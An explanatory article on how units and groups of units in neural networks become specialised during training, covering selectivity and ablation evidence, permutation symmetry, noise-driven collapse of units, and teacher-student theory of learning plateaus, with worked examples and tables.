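# How neurons and groups of neurons become specialised during neural network training

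## What does it mean for part of a network to be specialised?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. The function is made of small elements of the same kind, called units or neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function. At the start of training, no unit in a layer is assigned a particular job. By the end, researchers often find units that respond strongly to one kind of input and hardly at all to others, and groups of units whose removal damages one ability but leaves the rest intact. A unit or group is specialised if it serves some features of the input, or some tasks, much more than others. "Serves" is ambiguous here, because a unit can respond to something without being of much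 use for it.

### A small network and how it learns

The simplest network in which units can come to differ has one hidden layer, a single row of units between input and output:

f(x) = Σ a_i φ(w_i·x)

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Unit i has a list of input weights of the same length, w_i. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up gives the weighted sum w_i·x, and the activation function φ turns that sum into the unit's activity. One common choice of φ, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output weight a_i then sets how strongly, and with which sign, the activity counts towards the answer. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum, the bias, which the formula leaves out.)

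Suppose two ReLU units with weights w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (0, 1) receive an input of two numbers. For x = (3, 2), their activities are 3 and 2. Unit 1's activity depends only on the first number, so the unit is specialised in a trivial way. With w_1 = (1, 1), its activity would depend on both.

Theorists like this network because they can work out much of its behaviour exactly. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) is a recent analysis. Deep networks stack such layers, so the activities of one layer become the inputs of the next.

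Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are wrong. For the small network a usual choice is L, the average over the examples of ½(f(x) − y)², where y is the correct answer. Gradient descent works out how L would change if each weight rose slightly, and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers L. The input weights of unit i change in proportion to minus this gradient:

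∂L/∂w_i = average of (f(x) − y) · a_i · φ′(w_i·x) · x

The first factor, the error, is the same for every unit. The factors a_i and φ′(w_i·x), where φ′ is the slope of φ, depend only on the unit's own weights. Units therefore influence each other's input weights only through the shared error. Once one unit accounts for part of the answer, less of that part remains for the others to learn. In deeper networks, the backpropagation algorithm computes the same kind of gradient layer by layer. It made the amount of computation in a training step proportional to the amount needed to compute the output, which removed what *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) calls a choke point for the field.

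### Units, subnetworks and directions

The part of a network said to be specialised may be a single unit or a subnetwork, meaning a subset of the units or of the weights. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of six units, spread over six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, that raises the probability of words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Subsets of weights are a separate case because two tasks can use the same units but different connections between those units.

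At the third level, the specialised part is a direction in the space of a layer's activity. This space has one axis for each unit, and the layer's activity at any moment is a point in it. Several directions together span a subspace. For example, a layer might have two units with activities h_1 and h_2, where the answer to task A depends on the sum h_1 + h_2 and the answer to task B depends on the difference h_1 − h_2. Silencing either unit damages performance on both tasks. But if an experimenter subtracts the average of the two activities from each of them, the sum becomes zero and the difference is unchanged, which removes the information needed for task A without affecting task B. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) uses "single direction" for both the activity of one unit and a weighted combination of the activities of several.

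Units that respond to several unrelated features or tasks, like the two in this example, have mixed selectivity. A network full of them can look unspecialised to anyone who inspects it one unit at a time. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that this inference conflates a claim about neurons with a claim about the computation. They define three nested standards of modularity and search for subspaces that meet them. The strictest requires separate sets of units. A looser one allows a rotation of the axes first, which would be enough for the sum and the difference above. The loosest allows any invertible linear transformation that does not stretch the space too unevenly.

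### Structural and functional modularity

Groups can be visible in the wiring. A network has structural modularity when connections are denser or stronger within groups of units than between them. The usual score, Q, is the fraction of connections that fall inside groups minus the fraction to expect if the same connections ran at random, with each unit keeping its number of connections. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, give the value for two equal groups with every possible connection inside them and a fraction p of the possible connections between them:

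Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

Q is 0 when p = 1, where the groups exist in name only, and reaches its maximum of ½ when nothing connects them.

Functional modularity means that different computations depend on separable parts of the network. A wiring diagram alone can't establish this, because it depends on what happens when the network runs on its tasks. Two halves with few connections between them may learn the same thing, especially if both receive the whole input. When p is one tenth, Q is already about 0.41, but Béna and Goodman found only weak specialisation at such values in networks with two built-in modules. Conversely, the sum-and-difference layer has separable functions even though its units don't form groups.

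### Selectivity and causal role

The easiest evidence to gather is selectivity, the degree to which a unit responds more to one kind of input or task than to others. Morcos and colleagues adapted an index from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity on the class of inputs that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on pictures of dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8, while a unit with the same average for every class scores 0. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that a unit with a little information about every class also gets a low score.

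Researchers use ablation to test whether the network needs the unit. They replace the unit's activity with zero or another uninformative value and measure how far performance falls. The table below gives invented results for a network that has learned two yes-or-no tasks, on which guessing scores 50%.

| Units removed | When these units are active | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
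| None | – | 90% | 90% |
| Unit 1 | mostly on A | 89% | 90% |
| Unit 2 | mostly on A | 89% | 90% |
| Units 1 and 2 | mostly on A | 54% | 88% |
| Units 3 and 4 | mostly on B | 86% | 58% |
| Unit 5 | equally on both | 62% | 60% |

Any selectivity index would class unit 1 as a unit for task A, yet removing it lowers accuracy on that task by only one point. Unit 2 has the same function, and if the answer depends only on whether the output is positive or negative, half of the pair's combined contribution is enough for nearly every input. Removing both reduces accuracy on task A almost to chance, so the network needs at least one of the two. Unit 5, by contrast, is not selective for either task, but removing it has a large effect on both.

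The six "an" units in Llama behave much like units 1 and 2. Shilov and colleagues switched off nearly all the other units of the same kind in the six layers, then removed members of the group in every combination. They measured the damage as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's predicted probabilities for the next word do not change. The average divergence was 0.06 with all six units in place, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one missing, and 4.56 with all six missing. With only the strongest in place, it was 0.68. Not every group has this redundancy. In a group that supports copying words from earlier in the text, removing one particular unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

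Older work on image classifiers had already cast doubt on selectivity as a guide to importance. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues measured the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it. The correlation was close to zero (0.095) in a small network for handwritten digits and negative (−0.428) in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Single-unit ablation is a weak test for the reason the table illustrates, and it cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units. To get round this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a term to the loss that penalises selectivity during training. On CIFAR-10 they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of roughly two percentage points.

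Later findings suggest that selective units can matter early in training, but selectivity is still not a reliable proxy for a unit's importance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selective units appear in the first passes through the data, and that ablating them then does more harm than ablating them later. A selective unit's importance may therefore depend on the stage of training. In *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026), restoring the activity of units selective for speckle, a grainy kind of image noise, did not improve the network's reconstructions.

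Ablation can also mislead about what units specialise in, depending on the value that replaces their activity. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) picked the 12 units in the language model Qwen3-0.6B whose removal most affected its answers to questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units did almost nothing. But giving the same units the activities they had on other capital questions barely changed the answers. Their activities were nearly constant across questions, so zeroing had removed a steady signal that the model relies on, and there was no sign that this signal carried information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

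How often this happens is unclear. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared setting the activity of larger sets of units to zero with replacing it with its average in several language models, and found the sets about equally necessary under both methods. We also can't assume that zeroing is always harsher, because Morcos and colleagues found that substituting average values did more damage in their networks.

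### What a double dissociation adds

In the invented table, removing units 1 and 2 severely impairs task A but spares task B. The two units may be specialised for A, or A may be more fragile, so that any damage of that size would impair it first. The row for units 3 and 4 rules out the second explanation, because removing them severely impairs B and mostly spares A. Together, the two rows make a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists reason in this way about brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives the standard example of damage to Broca's area, which impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area, which impairs speech comprehension.

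Suppose that accuracy on both tasks depended on a single quantity, such as the capacity left after the damage, and never fell when that quantity rose. Accuracy on task A is lower without units 1 and 2 than without units 3 and 4, so removing units 1 and 2 must leave less capacity. But accuracy on task B is higher without units 1 and 2, so removing them must leave more capacity. These conclusions contradict each other, so accuracy on the two tasks cannot depend on a single quantity in this way. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives this proof for experiments on perception and credits it to Schmidt and Biafora.

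A double dissociation rules out an explanation based on a single quantity, but it isn't enough to infer two self-contained modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial literature in which double dissociations appear in distributed networks without strongly separable components. Dissociations also come in degrees. Béna and Goodman score the link between each group and each task from 0 to 1. They subtract one task's score from the other's for each group, then halve the gap between the two groups' results. If the score is the share of above-chance accuracy lost when a group is damaged, units 1 and 2 score 0.90 for A and 0.05 for B, a difference of 0.85. Units 3 and 4 score 0.10 and 0.80, a difference of −0.70. The network as a whole scores 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect division of labour.

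A successful intervention also doesn't show that one group is the only part responsible. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as one about The Lion King whose correct answer is Scar. Copying in the activities of 12 units from a simpler question, whose answer is Simba, made the model prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. Among the questions where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third.

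### Where the differences could come from

Training usually begins from a homogeneous initialisation, in which the programmer draws every weight in a layer independently from one distribution, such as a bell curve centred on zero. The units are statistically alike, so nobody could say before the draw which of them will end up doing what, but they are not identical, because each receives different numbers. If two units were exact copies, gradient descent would update them identically, because swapping two units together with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged (permutation symmetry).

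Researchers disagree about what turns such accidental differences into separate jobs. The learning dynamics might be enough, if gradient descent enlarges any small initial advantage a unit has. Or the division may come from the task, since Béna and Goodman's modules specialised only when the features of their inputs were meaningfully separable. Constraints, such as a limit on the number of units or connections, may push a network to form separate groups that it otherwise would not. The method of measurement may also make a network look more or less specialised than it is, as with Yavuz's zeroed units and the layer that looks mixed until someone takes the sum and the difference.

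## Why do identical neurons stay identical, and what makes them differ?

Suppose the small network described earlier has only two units, so that f(x) = a_1 φ(w_1·x) + a_2 φ(w_2·x), and write e = f(x) − y for its error on an example. Each unit then has two gradients, the one already given for its input weights and a similar one for its output weight:

∂L/∂w_i = average of e · a_i · φ′(w_i·x) · x

∂L/∂a_i = average of e · φ(w_i·x)

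If two units have the same input weights (w_1 = w_2) and output weights (a_1 = a_2), their gradients are equal whatever the data. Each update therefore changes both units by the same amount, and they stay identical throughout training. Together they contribute 2aφ(w·x) to the output, the same as a single unit with output weight 2a.

### Three updates by hand

Suppose the network should output 1 for the input (1, 0) and −1 for the input (0, 1). Two different ReLU units can do this if one passes on the first number with a positive output weight and the other passes on the second number with a negative one. A single ReLU unit can't, because its activity is never negative, so its contribution always has the sign of its output weight. At best it gets one example right and outputs 0 for the other, which leaves a loss of 0.25. Two identical units have the same limit.

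Both units start at w = (1, 1) and a = 0.5, with a learning rate (the factor that multiplies each gradient) of 0.1. The network outputs 1 for both examples, so the errors are 0 and 2. Each unit's gradient is (0, 0.5) for the input weights and 1 for the output weight, so the first update takes both units to w = (1, 0.95) and a = 0.4. The table continues this run and compares it with one that differs only in the starting sign of unit 2's output weight.

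| Updates | Identical start, both units | Opposite output weights, unit 1 | Opposite output weights, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | w = (1, 1), a = 0.5 | w = (1, 1), a = 0.5 | w = (1, 1), a = −0.5 |
| 1 | w = (1, 0.95), a = 0.4 | w = (1.025, 0.975), a = 0.5 | w = (0.975, 1.025), a = −0.5 |
| 2 | w = (1.004, 0.915), a = 0.326 | w = (1.049, 0.951), a = 0.502 | w = (0.951, 1.049), a = −0.502 |
| 3 | w = (1.010, 0.889), a = 0.271 | w = (1.073, 0.927), a = 0.507 | w = (0.927, 1.073), a = −0.507 |

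In the second run, the loss eventually approaches zero, and the two units have input weights of roughly (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5). Each unit now responds more strongly to a different input, but still responds to the other one.

Unequal output weights are enough to separate two neurons with the same input weights. On the first step, the difference between w_1 and w_2 changes by the learning rate times (a_2 − a_1) times the average of e · φ′(w·x) · x, so the input weights become different unless that average is zero. Unequal input weights also work, but slightly less directly. With w_1 = (1.1, 0.9), w_2 = (0.9, 1.1) and both output weights at 0.5, the first update changes both sets of input weights by the same amount. But the units' activities differ, so the output weights fall to 0.41 and 0.39, and from the second update on, the two sets of input weights also receive different updates.

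Neurons that start out different enough to separate in principle may still train poorly. In *Beyond Signal Propagation*, Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2020) trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits after giving groups of units the same input weights. Backpropagation could in theory separate the copies, yet test accuracy fell as the number of distinct units fell. Some of their results suggest that adding copies is worse than adding no units. Adding a little independent noise to the copies' starting weights largely removed the problem.

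### Starting from zero

Setting every weight to zero is a special case of identical units in which the weights often never change. The gradient for w_i is zero because it contains the factor a_i. The gradient for a_i contains the factor φ(0), which is also zero for ReLU and for tanh, a smooth S-shaped function that passes through the origin.

With the logistic sigmoid, for which φ(0) = ½, the output weights do get a gradient unless the errors average to zero, and the input weights get one a step later. The network then learns, but its units all remain identical.

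Starting only one of the two layers at zero can be harmless. If the output weights are zero and the input weights are random, the units have different activities, so their output weights receive different updates from the first training step.

### Many equivalent arrangements

Permutation symmetry holds because swapping two units only changes the order in which the network adds up their contributions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general identity, for any reordering π of the units in a layer:

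Σ a_π(i) φ(w_π(i)·x) = Σ a_i φ(w_i·x)

A layer of n different units therefore has n! equivalent arrangements, which is 6 for three units and more than 10^157 for a hundred. All of them have the same loss, so the random initialisation determines which one training reaches. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), separate training runs often produce essentially the same set of features in a layer and differ mainly in which unit carries which feature.

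The symmetry also gives a geometric reason why identical units stay identical. In the space of all possible weights, the points where units 1 and 2 have the same weights form a mirror. Swapping the units moves the network to its reflection on the other side, where the loss is the same. The loss therefore has no slope towards either side at the mirror itself, so gradient descent that starts there can only move along it.

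"Identical" has to mean identical weights here, because units with different weights can compute the same thing. A ReLU unit with input weights w = (2, 2) and output weight a = 0.25 makes the same contribution to the output as one with w = (1, 1) and a = 0.5. But the gradient for w is proportional to a, so the two units receive different updates and their contributions will generally become different.

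Identical units also stay identical under more elaborate optimisers. In *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025) prove that identical units receive identical updates under any learning rule that treats units interchangeably. The proof covers Adam, which adjusts each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients, as long as those averages are also equal. For units that are close but not equal, they bound how fast the distance between them can change. If η is the learning rate and K the largest curvature of the loss, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance by a factor between 1 − ηK and 1 + ηK. With ηK = 0.1, two units that start a millionth apart need at least 145 steps to reach a distance of 1. Near-identical units can therefore cause a plateau, where training stalls for a while, even though nothing prevents them from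 separating.

### Noise that separates units and noise that doesn't

Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adds more randomness by computing each update from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. This noise can't separate identical units, because a different minibatch changes e and x in the gradients above in the same way for both units. Random errors in the labels can't separate them either, for the same reason.

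Noise that affects each unit separately can make identical units differ. The standard example is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Suppose it switches off unit 1 in the first step of the identical start above. Dropout usually rescales the remaining activities, but this example leaves that out. Unit 1 stays at w = (1, 1) and a = 0.5, while unit 2 moves to w = (1.0125, 0.9625) and a = 0.45.

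Blumenfeld and colleagues tested how little of this noise is enough. They built ConstNet, a deep image classifier in which almost all weights start at zero and all units in a layer start out computing the same thing. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, keep signals and gradients flowing despite the zeros. They trained it on CIFAR-10:

| Starting weights | Source of difference between units | Test accuracy |
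|---|---|---|
| Random | the initialisation | 95.40% |
| Almost all zero | dropout of 1% | 95.46% |
| Almost all zero | rounding on the graphics processor | 95.37% |
| Almost all zero | none | 24.79% |

Graphics processors add up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the rounding errors vary with it. Surprisingly, those errors were enough to replace random initialisation, at least in final accuracy. But training from a zero start lagged by a few epochs (passes through the data) and failed at high learning rates. When rounding errors were the only source of differences, training on some hardware also stayed at 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, for an unpredictable number of epochs. A tiny difference that has to grow step by step would produce such a delay.

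The difference between units also has to pass through the network. In a related design with 13 convolutional layers, Blumenfeld and colleagues initialised some layers to average all the units of the previous layer, which removes most of the difference between those units. Accuracy was 94% with no such layers, 88% with five and 45% with seven.

### Forces that pull units together

Minibatch noise can't separate identical units, but it can push similar ones together. Two nearly equal units get nearly equal noise in their updates, and the difference in noise shrinks in proportion to the distance between them. Random changes proportional to a quantity tend to shrink it, even when the changes average to zero. If a distance is equally likely to grow or shrink by half, one increase and one decrease, in either order, leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original distance.

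Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, worked out when this effect wins. They approximate SGD by a continuous random process. In the simplest case, where a single number measures how far the network is from the point at which the units coincide, the process is attracted to that point if

L″ + ½D″ > 0

L″ is the curvature of the loss at the point where the units are identical, and it is negative if separating them would lower the loss. D measures the strength of the noise, which is zero at that point, and D″ measures how steeply it rises on either side. If L″ is −1 and D″ is 3, the sum is −1 + 3/2 = 0.5, and the units collapse together even though separating them would lower the loss. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the minibatch size, so a larger learning rate should produce more collapse. The same analysis applies to a unit whose weights all shrink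 to zero, if φ(0) = 0. With many weights the condition is more complicated, and Chen and colleagues prove only that it is sufficient.

They found large clusters of units with nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights in their trained networks, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent units, as the theory predicts. Changing the minibatch size had complicated effects that the simple ratio doesn't explain. They replaced ReLU with a smoother function, GELU, to avoid ReLU's additional symmetry, so the counts don't carry over directly to ReLU networks.

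Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, has a similar effect without any noise. Input weights of (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) have a sum of squares of 4.04, and replacing both with their average, (1, 1), reduces it to 4. The reduction is proportional to the square of the distance between the units. If the loss is smooth, mirror symmetry makes any benefit of keeping two close units apart proportional to that square too, so a finite penalty can outweigh it. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) proves this for mirror symmetries in general and contrasts it with linear regression, where weight decay would have to be infinite to remove a weight entirely.

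Whether two units can become exactly equal depends on the learning rate η. Yang and colleagues' bound implies that gradient descent with ηK below 1 can bring units ever closer but never make them equal, while above 1 they can merge. Ordinary training may well push ηK above 1, because full-batch gradient descent tends to raise the curvature to about 2/η. Units that have merged cannot split again at any learning rate. Yang and colleagues tested these predictions only on small networks.

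In the most recent follow-up, *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, Ramachandran and Sra (2026) argue that collapse happens in discrete steps and that interchangeable subnetworks can merge as whole blocks. They compared 32 units in a flat layer with 32 units in a binary tree, in which pairs, pairs of pairs and so on are interchangeable. The tree ended as a single cluster in 47% of runs, sometimes by merging two halves of 16 at once, while the flat layer lost units one at a time and stopped at two clusters. In a toy model, merged units separated again after a switch to a new task, which is possible because "merged" here means very close, not necessarily identical.

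Their evidence from realistic networks is weaker. In a small transformer, the architecture behind language models, their condition for trapping pairs of units held at only 50 to 62% of checkpoints. They inferred the merging from a summary measure of the weight matrices, without tracking individual units.

### Does symmetry organise learning as a whole?

Training thus includes symmetry breaking, in which interchangeable units come to differ, and symmetry restoration, in which they become alike again or vanish. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that these two processes are the main cause of sudden jumps during learning, the match between a network's complexity and that of its task, and the increasingly abstract representations in deeper layers.

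To study the jumps, they trained a five-layer network with 64 units per layer to imitate another, fixed network, starting from weights near zero. The loss fell rapidly at about the times when pairs of first-layer units moved apart. That timing fits the hypothesis, but units learning something new would move apart in any case, so it can't establish whether the separation causes the drop in loss or the reverse.

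Small networks trained with weight decay ended with more near-identical units when the network they imitated was simpler or the labels were noisier. In the ConstNet experiments, the correlation between units' weights ended up similar in almost all layers, whether the units had started out identical or random. These results suggest that the number of different units in a trained network may depend little on how different the units were at first. Ziyin and colleagues also conjecture, but prove only in a special case, that regularisation (pressures such as weight decay) keeps non-identical units a minimum distance apart, which would limit their number however wide the layer is.

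Image classifiers often show neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's activity becomes almost the same for all images of a class. When Ziyin and colleagues removed the symmetries from a ResNet-18, using the method from *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024), the variation within classes no longer vanished. This intervention is better evidence that symmetries affect representations than a coincidence in timing would be, but it concerns only one phenomenon, and their accompanying theorem about representations covers only networks without nonlinear functions.

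As well as small networks, Ziyin and colleagues measured two pretrained vision transformers. Their attention layers had similar degrees of symmetry, although one model was nearly four times as large as the other. The team did not test a large language model, and much of the theory they build on comes from work also led by Ziyin. They concede that symmetry usually produces these effects only in combination with noise or regularisation, that some of the effects can occur without symmetry, and that something more fundamental may underlie it. There is good evidence that symmetry can shape learning in small networks, but it is still a conjecture that symmetry is the primary cause in AI systems generally.

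## How do neurons stop being interchangeable during training?

Random initialisation makes the units of a layer different, but at first no unit suits one part of the task much better than the other units do. To observe how this changes, researchers need to know what the parts of the task are, which they don't for real data. In the teacher–student setup, a fixed network, the teacher, labels random inputs, and a second network, the student, trains on those labels. The teacher's hidden units are then the known parts of the task, and a student unit has specialised once it resembles one of them much more than the rest.

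In *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* (1995), Saad and Solla reduced training in this setup to equations for a few quantities. Most later theory of specialisation builds on their method.

### Fifteen numbers instead of thousands

Both networks are soft committee machines, which means the small network described earlier with every output weight fixed at 1:

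f(x) = Σ φ(w_i·x) for the student, and y = Σ φ(b_n·x) for the teacher

Here w_i is the weight vector of student unit i and b_n is that of teacher unit n. The activation function φ(z) = erf(z/√2) is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Each input is a list of N independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student trains on each example only once, which physicists call online learning.

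Saad and Solla describe the student by two sets of overlaps:

R_in = w_i·b_n and Q_ik = w_i·w_k

R measures how much a student unit resembles a teacher unit, and Q measures how much two student units resemble each other. If two units' weight vectors both have length 1, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them. With three units in each network, there are nine values of R and six different values of Q (three squared lengths and three pairs). These fifteen numbers replace 3,000 weights when N is 1,000, and fifteen are still enough when N is a million.

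For large N, the generalisation error, which is the average loss on new examples, depends on the student's weights only through the overlaps R and Q. The weighted sums u_i = w_i·x and v_n = b_n·x each add up many independent random terms, so they jointly follow a Gaussian distribution. This distribution has mean zero, so it depends only on its variances and covariances. These are the overlaps, since the average of u_i v_n is R_in and the average of u_i u_k is Q_ik.

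The overlaps also determine their own rate of change. With error e = f(x) − y, one training example changes w_i by −(η/N) · e φ′(u_i) x, where η is the learning rate. Taking the inner product with b_n shows that R_in changes by −(η/N) · e φ′(u_i) v_n. For large N a single example barely moves any overlap, and over many examples the random parts cancel. Saad and Solla can therefore measure time t as the number of examples divided by N and replace the individual steps with smooth equations:

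dR_in/dt = −η · average of e φ′(u_i) v_n

dQ_ik/dt = −η · average of e [φ′(u_i) u_k + φ′(u_k) u_i] + η² · average of e² φ′(u_i) φ′(u_k)

The term with η² comes from multiplying the updates of two units on the same example, and it matters little when the learning rate is small. Every average on the right again involves only Gaussian variables whose covariances are overlaps, so the averages depend on the weights only through the overlaps. Saad and Solla give explicit formulas for these averages in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, so a computer can solve the equations step by step.

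### From the initial fall to convergence

Saad and Solla solved the equations for three student units and three teacher units, with η = 0.1 and teacher vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The table gives the values at three points. The plateau values come from their formulas for very small learning rates, and the initial error follows from the range of starting lengths they used.

| Quantity | Start | Plateau | End |
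|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the teacher unit that it will match | about 0 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Overlap with each of the other teacher units | about 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Overlap between two student units | about 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Squared length of a student unit's weight vector | 0 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Generalisation error | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.02 | 0 |

The error first falls quickly, by at least 95%, without any specialisation. All three student units move towards the same vector, 0.26 · (b_1 + b_2 + b_3), which is equally similar to every teacher unit. Identical units can reduce the error this much because the S-shaped curve is almost a straight line near zero. If it were exactly straight, the teacher's output would depend only on the sum of its weight vectors, and the student could match that sum with identical units.

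The error then plateaus. During this plateau, the student units can have clearly different weights and still be interchangeable as far as the task is concerned. In the run with η = 0.1, each unit's weight vector also had a component perpendicular to all the teacher vectors. These components were typically unrelated from one unit to the next, contributed nothing to the task and slightly raised the error.

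The plateau is a balanced but unstable state. Suppose a student unit's overlap with one teacher unit rises by a small amount r, its overlaps with the other two fall by r/2 each, and the other student units change in the same way, each towards a different teacher unit. Saad and Solla show that this pattern grows, although to first order it leaves the error unchanged. In this model, at least, the units therefore start to specialise while the loss still looks flat. The experiments of Ziyin and colleagues left open whether specialisation or the fall in loss starts first.

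Once the differences are large, the error falls again and the student units stop resembling each other. The student then approaches the teacher exponentially fast if the learning rate is below about 1.8 for three units. Which student unit ends up matching which teacher unit depends on the starting weights and on competition between the units.

The units escape simultaneously here because all teacher units are equally important. When they differ in importance, Saad and Solla find that the escapes happen in sequence, starting with the most important teacher units. If the teacher has more units than the student, each student unit still becomes matched to one teacher unit, but it also partly imitates the unmatched ones. For three student units and four teacher units, their approximate formulas give each student unit an overlap of about 0.93 with its own teacher unit, 0.03 with those matched to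 the other student units, and 0.31 with the unmatched one.

### How long the plateau lasts

Let δ be the difference between a student unit's overlap with its favourite teacher unit and its overlap with the others. Near the balanced state, δ grows in proportion to its own size, so dδ/dt = λδ. The solution is

δ(t) = δ_0 e^{λt}

where δ_0 is the difference at the start. If the plateau ends when δ reaches some visible size δ*, setting δ(t*) = δ* and taking logarithms gives the escape time:

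t* = (1/λ) ln(δ*/δ_0)

Take λ = 0.02 and δ* = 0.5 as illustrative values. A starting difference of 0.01 gives t* = 50 × ln 50, or about 196 time units. A starting difference of 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, gives 50 × ln 5,000, or about 426. Making the starting difference another hundred times smaller would add the same 230 units again. Doubling the growth rate, by contrast, halves the whole time. (The exponential law is only accurate while δ is small, so these are estimates.)

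For K units in each network, Saad and Solla calculate the growth rate as λ = η/τ, with

τ = (π/2K) (2K − 1)^{1/2} (2K + 1)^{3/2}

For three units, τ is 21.7, so λ is about 0.0046 at a learning rate of 0.1. As the number of units K grows, τ approaches 2πK, so networks with more units escape more slowly.

The plateau in their best-known figure is long largely because of the starting values. They drew the initial overlaps between 0 and 10⁻¹², but random vectors have overlaps of order 1/√N, so 10⁻¹² would correspond to about 10²⁴ inputs. The formula predicts that δ needs about 5,500 time units to reach 0.1 from 10⁻¹², but only about 500 from 0.01, which is typical of 10,000 inputs. With that many inputs, 500 time units is still 5 million examples, so the plateau remains at realistic sizes but is much shorter than in the figure.

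*Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) confirms that the plateau's length depends on the logarithm of the spread in the initial overlaps. The training algorithm also affects the length, so a long plateau isn't a fixed property of the task. Vicente and Caticha (1997), in *Functional optimization of online algorithms in multilayer neural networks*, derived the update rule that reduces the error most per example, and in their simulations it produced far shorter plateaus than ordinary online backpropagation.

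### How much data specialisation needs

The online equations assume an endless supply of new examples. When training reuses a fixed set, the weights become correlated with the particular examples in it. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, point out that if the number of examples is proportional to N, the weighted sums are then no longer Gaussian, so R and Q are not enough to describe training. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks*, describe the equations needed to follow training over repeated passes as much more complicated.

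Physicists can more easily calculate where noisy training would settle, if it ran for long enough, than the path it would take. They treat training as a random process that visits each setting of the weights with probability proportional to e^{−βE}, where E is the total error on the P training examples and a large β means little noise. A setting with lower error is more probable, but far more settings have unspecialised neurons than specialised ones. With few examples, the unspecialised settings therefore dominate even though they fit worse.

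In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (1998), Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr applied this method to S-shaped units, in the limit of strong noise and correspondingly many examples. They measured the amount of data by α = βP/(NK), which is β times the number of examples per student weight. They measured specialisation by Δ = R − S, where R is a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and S is its overlap with each other teacher unit.

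With two units, Δ is zero up to α = 23.7 and then grows continuously from zero. With three or more, it jumps, which physicists call a first-order transition. For five units the sequence is:

| Amount of data α | What happens with five S-shaped units |
|---|---|
| 44.3 | A specialised solution appears, but the unspecialised one still dominates |
| 46.6 | The specialised solution becomes the dominant one |
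| 62.8 | The unspecialised solution stops being stable |

Between α = 46.6 and α = 62.8, training may remain stuck in the unspecialised state although the data favour the specialised one. Biehl and colleagues regard such states as the counterpart of the plateaus in online learning. This range becomes very large in wide networks. The specialised state becomes the favoured one at α = 69.1, but the unspecialised state stays stable up to α = 4πK, where K is the number of units. For 100 units, that is about 1,257.

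ReLU units behave differently. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, studied networks with many units, though far fewer units than inputs, and found that Δ rises continuously from zero. They didn't need to assume strong noise, and the critical number of examples per weight is

P/(NK) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2

This gives 6.9 for β = 1, 1.8 for β = 5 and 0.57 without noise. Just above the critical number, Δ grows as the square root of the excess.

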